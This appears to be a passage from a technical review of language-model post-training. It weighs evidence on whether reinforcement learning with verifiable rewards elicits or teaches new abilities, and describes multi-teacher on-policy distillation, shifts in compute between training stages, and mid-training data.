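Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with Qwen2.5 models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts (pass@128).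 The base models received no solved examples in their prompts, so the test probably understated what they could do.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model didn't, and failed four that its starting model had solved.

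Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Their standard may have been generous. One of the two base model solutions they print as correct contains two addition errors, 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, which cancel to give the right final answer. The programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

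*Distillation* trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved substantially more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Further training could therefore extend what a model of this size was able to solve, although RLVR did not do so in these experiments.

### What longer training did

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for longer on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH dataset. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

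| Training steps | Training problems | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Pass@256 fell as training went on, and Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. But the 450 training steps, at 128 problems each, went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems and by only 3 on new ones. Much of the later training was evidently overfitting, so pass@256 may not fall in a long run with more varied problems.

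The results after 150 steps are also less negative than the paper's general conclusion. All six RLVR algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500, and three did so on the new Omni-MATH problems. These differences are too small to show that RLVR taught the model anything, but they don't show a loss of ability either. RLVR consistently made single attempts much more reliable and hardly changed how many problems the model could solve in 256 attempts.

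Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite ProRL, a prolonged training run by Liu and colleagues, as evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Sun and colleagues add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell why a model improved.

### Combining skills the model already has

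In a controlled experiment, researchers can choose which skills a model has before RLVR starts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that transform text, for instance by reversing or repeating it, and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. The model first learned each function with its definition in the prompt. The researchers then removed the definitions and asked for the result of nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x), 3).

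The blog post *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which explains the paper, reports that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them, but adding problems with two nested functions did. The model then solved problems with more nested functions than it had trained on. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the nested problems didn't generalize in this way.

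The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had practised combining text functions did better at Countdown than one that hadn't, as long as both had learned the basic skills the game requires.

With single functions, the gap between the models before and after RL closed with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. With three or more nested functions, a large gap remained. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier result holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well. This is a good objection to the MATH-500 result, because the base model's pass@256 was 96.2%, so training could add only 19 of the 500 problems. The objection is weaker for Omni-MATH, where the base model failed on about 30% of the problems and RLVR still added almost nothing.

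*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports Yuan and colleagues with a small model whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. The model had learned only simple rules for rewriting symbols. After training with a reward for correct final answers, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

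*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with this. Its models had to solve chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the individual parts. The difficulty of the first RL problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues' model practised on two nested functions, which it could probably get right occasionally. A model that has never seen a chain may almost never complete one with three parts, and so get no signal to learn from.

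Results on ordinary mathematics are weaker. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the models usually failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, but that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. An experiment that trains models only on separate skills could therefore underestimate what RL can do.

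Whether a new combination of steps counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define "ability". Either way, being able to combine steps would be valuable, because most difficult work in mathematics and programming consists of familiar steps in a new order.

### Puzzles the model never solved

Sun and colleagues looked for a task that a model couldn't do at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles. A program can remove the first colour on the tape and branch on it, or add a colour to the end. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

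Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because no group of attempts contained a correct program.

The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This gave the model a signal to learn from, but by itself almost never led to a fully correct program. After this warm-up, they rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly, which Sun and colleagues call *grokking*. The trained model eventually solved the whole test set.

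This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could find by sampling. Still, the starting model probably had some of the necessary knowledge, since it was already instruction-tuned and the puzzles resemble finite automata, simple pattern-detecting machines taught in computer science courses. The result fits Li and Liu's category of "barrier-crossing discovery" because the model needed rewards for partial success.

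The method also had limits. When the researchers replaced the warm-up with practice on other puzzles, pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target family, but equally difficult number-comparison puzzles didn't. On a harder family, the success rate stayed at zero even with rewards for partial success.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on features such as a moving box and gravity separately, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still nearly always failed on unfamiliar kinds of motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever. *OMEGA* likewise finds accuracy near zero on most mathematics problems that need a new strategy. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code than in mathematics because a program can join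 existing parts, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new line of reasoning.

### A chess model from pretraining to RL

These experiments all start from a model whose earlier training is fixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) trained chess models from scratch to vary the pretraining too. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on games between people on the website Lichess.

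| Stage | Training data | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 52 billion tokens of games | Predicting the next move |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33,000 puzzles with reasoning | Listing possible continuations, then choosing one |
| Reinforcement learning | 62,300 puzzles | Finding the whole solution, with GRPO and groups of 8 |

The models' vocabulary has only 81 tokens, and their reasoning consists entirely of chess moves. A pretrained model with 200 million parameters supplied the continuations for the fine-tuning examples. In the RL stage, a solution with any wrong move received a reward of 0. The researchers removed from the pretraining data every game that passed through a position in the puzzle sets, so the puzzles would be new to the models.

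### Pretraining loss predicts the result of RL

Shen and colleagues ran RL on 36 pretrained models, at four sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters and with different amounts of pretraining. They described the resulting pass@1, *R*, with a formula:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here *L* is the pretraining loss on new games, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the compute spent on RL. The function *f* gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and *g* gives the gain from each tenfold increase.

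A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 with little RL compute and 0.99 with the most. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL (a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of *T*). When the researchers predicted each run's score from the other 35 runs, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they fitted the formula only to smaller models and used it to predict the largest, the typical error was about 5 points, so the formula is less reliable for sizes beyond those tested.

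These results show how much RL depends on the model it starts from, but they fit both accounts of what RL does. A better pretrained model may already have more abilities for RL to elicit, or it may learn new ones more easily.

Measurements with 16 attempts support the elicitation explanation. RL raised pass@1 in every run, and more RL raised it further. Pass@16 also improved in the 20-million-parameter model, but it stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. In those larger models, more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL with the same compute.

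### How RL changed the choice of moves

A flat pass@16 could mean that RL only *sharpened* the model's preferences, making likely moves more likely. Shen and colleagues tested this by comparing the move probabilities after RL with those after fine-tuning, raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, an $\alpha$ of 2 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. This kind of sharpening never changes the order of the moves. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best fit after 750 steps had a slope of 1.13, which means slight sharpening. That fit explained only 56% of the variation in the log probabilities, so RL must also have reordered some moves.

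On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. Two other changes were more common on harder puzzles. In *tail discovery*, a correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three. In *wrong-mode amplification*, the correct move stayed outside the top three while the most likely wrong move became even more likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95% and the correct move a probability of almost zero. The correct move was still unlikely after fine-tuning, but RL made it the most likely move.

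Shen and colleagues use the two changes to explain the flat pass@16. RL makes some correct moves likely enough to be sampled, but on other puzzles it makes a wrong move even more likely, and an average across puzzles can hide both effects.

Tail discovery is weaker evidence of teaching than it may seem. A move with a probability of 5% appears at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time, so many of these moves were rare but within reach. But the puzzles were new, and the model had never received a reward for them, so it must have learned something general about which moves to prefer or how to look for them.

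Changes in the models' written reasoning suggest that they searched better after RL. They considered more alternatives, proposed better moves for both sides and mentioned the correct move more often. But they didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

### The check on mathematics

Chess differs from language in that its vocabulary is tiny, every puzzle has a single solution, and the models need no knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They took 14 versions of the model, saved from 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then ran RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems.

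Similarly, versions with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. The check supports the link between pretraining and the result of RL, but it covers only one model size and reports only pass@1, so it doesn't show whether the findings about pass@16 and rare correct moves also apply to mathematics.

### Lambert's case for elicitation

Lambert sees the success of RLVR as strong support for the view that post-training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert's early 2025 post on the newsletter Interconnects, compares a base model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then greatly improves the car through aerodynamics and other adjustments. Similarly, Lambert's colleagues raised OLMoE Instruct's average score from 35 to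 48 by improving its post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

Developers had used up to 14.3 million supervised examples to teach models mathematics, but RLVR on a few thousand problems produced much better results. Lambert infers from this efficiency that RL reinforces behaviour already latent in the base model. He still rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, because a change that makes a model reason at length and solve harder problems is far from superficial. He also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, although it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

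A small number of problems is weak evidence for elicitation, however, because the model attempts each one many times. Sun and colleagues used only 742 training puzzles, fewer than in Lambert's examples, on a task that the model had failed 12,800 times. At their standard setting of 768 attempts per step, the model made about 346,000 attempts in the 450 steps before the breakthrough.

Other results support Lambert more directly. Wang and colleagues found that supplying the word "Okay" improved base Olmo about as much as RL had. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base model's pass@256 on new Omni-MATH problems was more than 40 points above the trained models' pass@1, so even after RLVR the models couldn't reliably solve many of the problems the base model occasionally solved. Elicitation explains most of the measured gain on mathematics problems like these. It explains much less of the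 gain on deeply nested functions and the factory puzzles, where the starting models failed even with many attempts and training rewarded either simpler combinations or partial success.

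## How current models combine the stages

OpenAI made InstructGPT by running the stages of post-training one after another on a single model. Many developers now train several specialized copies of a model and combine them at the end. They also use much more reinforcement learning (RL) and have moved some of the instruction data into pretraining. The table's figures for Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from Lambert's textbook, and those for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash come from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

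| Model | Supervised examples | Source of preferences | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 13,000 | Human rankings for 33,000 prompts | 31,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million | About 1 million pairs of responses | About 10,000 prompts with checkable answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Over 100,000, then about 800,000 | Reward models in the last stage | Large-scale, until benchmark scores level off |
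| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | Millions | An AI judge with written criteria | A separate run for each specialist, with about 320,000 agent tasks in all |

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Tülu 3 was trained on about 80 times as many supervised examples as InstructGPT. Other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, wrote most of Tülu 3's examples. When these models are stronger than the base model, training on their examples may give it abilities it lacked. The preference stage made Tülu 3 chattier and also improved its skills, and the small reinforcement learning stage then improved its mathematics in particular.

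DeepSeek made RL the main stage. It began with a trial model, R1-Zero, which it trained by RL directly on the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any instruction tuning. For this to work, the base model must already have been able to solve some of the problems. DeepSeek then made R1 in four steps:

1. It collected over 100,000 samples of reasoning from R1-Zero, filtered them heavily and fine-tuned the base model on them.
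2. It ran RL on reasoning problems until the benchmark scores levelled off.
3. It sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the good ones and used them to build a set of about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning. About three quarters were reasoning problems and the rest were general requests.
4. It ran RL again, on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests scored by reward models.

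Supervised fine-tuning came both before and after the main RL stage, and both times RL had helped produce the examples. If fine-tuning on such examples improves a model, the skill may still have come from RL on an earlier model.

### Training specialists separately

A general assistant has to do mathematics, fix software, search the web and hold a conversation. These skills need different rewards and tools, and training on all of them at once can improve one while making another worse. Training on them in sequence can also weaken skills learned earlier. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model first on instruction following, then on mathematics and then on software engineering. Its mathematics scores fell during the software stage.

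MiMo-V2-Flash's developers were the first to document *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD), a method that many now use. They fine-tuned a base model on a broad set of examples, made several copies and trained most of them by RL, each in a single field. These specialists then became the teachers of one student, which started from the same fine-tuned model. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has written itself.

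The number of specialists varies by model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Motif 3* (2026) has seven, Kimi K3 has nine according to Lambert, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has twelve. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has more than ten. Lambert notes that labs are far from unanimous about the method, and that some combine it with older methods. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of RL before distillation.

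DeepSeek changed the order further by no longer making instruction tuning a separate step before targeted elicitation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training each specialist from the base model with its own supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL. Instruction following is one of the specialist fields, alongside mathematics and programming. On-policy distillation replaces the previous model's mixed RL stage.

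### One update step

Suppose the student receives a problem that requires multiplying 18 by 12. In the version that Ma and colleagues used for most of their experiments, one update has four parts:

1. The student writes a complete answer, and the program records the probability the student gave to each token.
2. The program sends the answer to the mathematics specialist.
3. The specialist processes the student's answer without writing one of its own, and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
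4. The program adjusts the student's weights to make tokens that the specialist considers more likely than the student did more probable, and the others less probable.

The advantage of each token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_S$ the student's, both given the problem and the answer so far. Ma and colleagues limit it to between −5 and 5. The table uses invented probabilities for an answer in which the student makes a mistake and then notices it.

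| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Specialist's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 206 | 0.20 | 0.01 | −3.00 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.48 |

Training makes the wrong product less likely and makes "Wait" more likely after it. With GRPO, all three tokens would get the same advantage, and the model would learn nothing if every attempt failed. The specialist's probabilities instead provide feedback on each token of every attempt.

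Averaged over the tokens the student might write at a given point, the advantage is

$$\sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}=-\text{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

This is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and negative otherwise, so maximizing it moves the student towards the specialist.

The simpler alternative is to fine-tune the student on the specialist's answers. The specialist would rarely write "206", so the student would get little practice at recovering from that mistake. When the student later makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text missing from its training. Researchers call this problem *exposure bias*, and on-policy training avoids it.

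However, the student gets feedback only on what it writes. If it almost never takes a necessary step, the specialist can almost never reward that step. Some developers, including those of Beam and Solar Open 2, compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. This makes the feedback less noisy, but the formula still weights each token by the student's probability.

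### How much the student retains

Ma and colleagues compared several ways of combining three specialists. The last column gives the share of the specialists' improvement that the combined model kept, averaged over the three fields. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix real software problems.

| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Improvement kept |
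|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| RL on all three fields at once | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| RL on one field after another | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
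| On-policy distillation | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

The distilled model's lead over mixed RL, which trains on all three fields at once, is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half of it comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the distilled model solved eight more of the 500 tasks in a single run. Ma and colleagues also report that distillation needed far fewer training samples, about 25,000 to 30,000 in two of the fields compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for mixed RL. But these figures exclude the samples used to train the specialists, about 150,000 to 175,000 per field.

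The practical advantages may explain the method's popularity better. Teams can work on different specialists at the same time, with different rewards and settings. If one training run fails, the others can continue.

In the full-size MiMo-V2-Flash, distillation raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above the specialist's 93.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, the student went from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the specialist's 74.2%. It improved less on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, where it rose from 42.5% to 45.4% while the best teacher scored 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although the best teacher in that area was an earlier version of the student.

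Later papers have examined why some skills carry over better than others. *Open-MOPD* (2026) finds uneven results even when every problem goes to the right specialist. One cause is that the loss is summed over tokens, so fields with long answers influence training more. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) gives each specialist equal weight and starts the student from a merger of the specialists. Its student kept 97.0% of the average improvement of six specialists, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. Training may not be necessary, since *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists from the same base model by calculating new weights for each layer, using a few hundred of the specialists' own answers.

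### Why the teachers need to be related to the student

Ma and colleagues also replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell to 51.6%, below its starting score. When the method used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4%.

This is probably because the larger model's probabilities were too different from the student's. At the start of training, the average KL divergence per token was about 0.19 for the larger model and 0.04 for the original specialist. A divergence of 0.04 means the specialist gave the student's tokens, on a geometric average, about 4% less probability than the student did. So after RL, the specialist's predictions were still very similar to those of the model it came from. This is consistent with elicitation,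 but a small average can hide large changes at a few important tokens, and those may determine whether a solution works.

A model can still learn from an unrelated teacher through ordinary fine-tuning, as the Qwen model that Yue and colleagues tested had learned from DeepSeek-R1. On-policy distillation is better suited to combining skills that related models have already acquired. Whether those models acquired the skills through elicitation or new learning during the earlier RL is a separate question.

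### How labs divide their compute

In the newsletter post *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert writes that post-training went from "a fairly lightweight process" to the main source of progress in 18 months. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), one of the talks summarized in the post, includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute.

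| Stage | First quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including RL | 5% | 55% |

The direction of the change is probably right, but the exact figures are uncertain because the later quarters are estimates and Lambert cites the chart through a news site, OfficeChai. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research (including training) and serving users. This suggests that training of all kinds takes a large share, but it can't confirm the shift from pretraining to post-training.

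Other evidence supports the shift. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of progress. RL on long tasks also takes a lot of compute. Lambert shows a Microsoft AI chart in which the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

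Pretraining compute may have grown even as its share of the total fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the two companies' combined compute grew only tenfold over the period of the chart, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one.

The shares may also exaggerate how many calculations RL performs. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, because much of the time in RL is spent generating text. If the chart measures chip time, post-training gets about eight times as much as pretraining in late 2026. If all post-training is RL and chips run at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, post-training would perform only about four times as many calculations as pretraining.

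Even with these uncertainties, the estimate undermines an older argument for elicitation, which was that tuning used too little compute to teach a model much. Tuning took 0.6% of the pretraining budget for OPT-IML and less than 2% for InstructGPT, but the argument no longer applies to the newest models. However, a large compute budget doesn't prove that RL teaches new skills, since much of it may go into repeated attempts that make existing skills more reliable.

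### Mid-training

Developers have also added instructions and reasoning late in pretraining, often during mid-training. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers pretrained it on 27 trillion tokens, using a broad mixture of text for the first 22 trillion. For the next 4 trillion, they increased the share of code and included about 5% synthetic reasoning data. This synthetic data amounted to about 200 billion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as OPT-IML used for all its instruction tuning. They used the last trillion tokens mainly to extend the length of text the model could process.

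With two solved examples in the prompt, the resulting base model scored 35.3% on AIME problems, while the base version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 24.8%. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, MiMo's base model scored lower, at 20.6% against 27.0%. We would expect this pattern if the added data improved reasoning more than knowledge, but the models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

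NVIDIA put even more instruction-like data into the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The mixture included examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning for code, science and general requests. It also included synthetic questions with answers, modelled on the training questions, but not the test questions, of many public benchmarks. In a trial on a related base model, adding this data during another 100 billion tokens of training raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%. The average mathematics score hardly changed. The gain on GPQA could reflect new knowledge, better reasoning or practice with similar questions.

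Nemotron's base model was trained only to predict text, but some of that text consisted of instructions and good responses, which blurs the meaning of "base model". Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss, so the loss doesn't distinguish the two stages. A developer could move a million examples from the start of post-training to the end of pretraining and perhaps get almost the same final model. Anyone comparing the base and tuned models would then attribute the effect of those examples to pretraining.

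With open models such as Olmo 3, researchers can examine the training data and test versions of the model saved before mid-training. Wang and colleagues used this access to trace much of the effect of the opening "Okay" to Olmo's mid-training data and to check that it already helped before that stage. Most of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results come from versions saved before mid-training, which makes them better evidence of what ordinary pretraining provides.

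Even that doesn't show where an ability first came from, because other models now write part of the pretraining data. NVIDIA used a Qwen3 reasoning model to write the reasoning for some of Nemotron's pretraining questions. Lambert describes the larger Qwen3 models as following a recipe like DeepSeek-R1's, centred on RL. A skill that RL developed in one model can therefore reach the next through pretraining text, and researchers who test the next model before post-training will already find the skill there.
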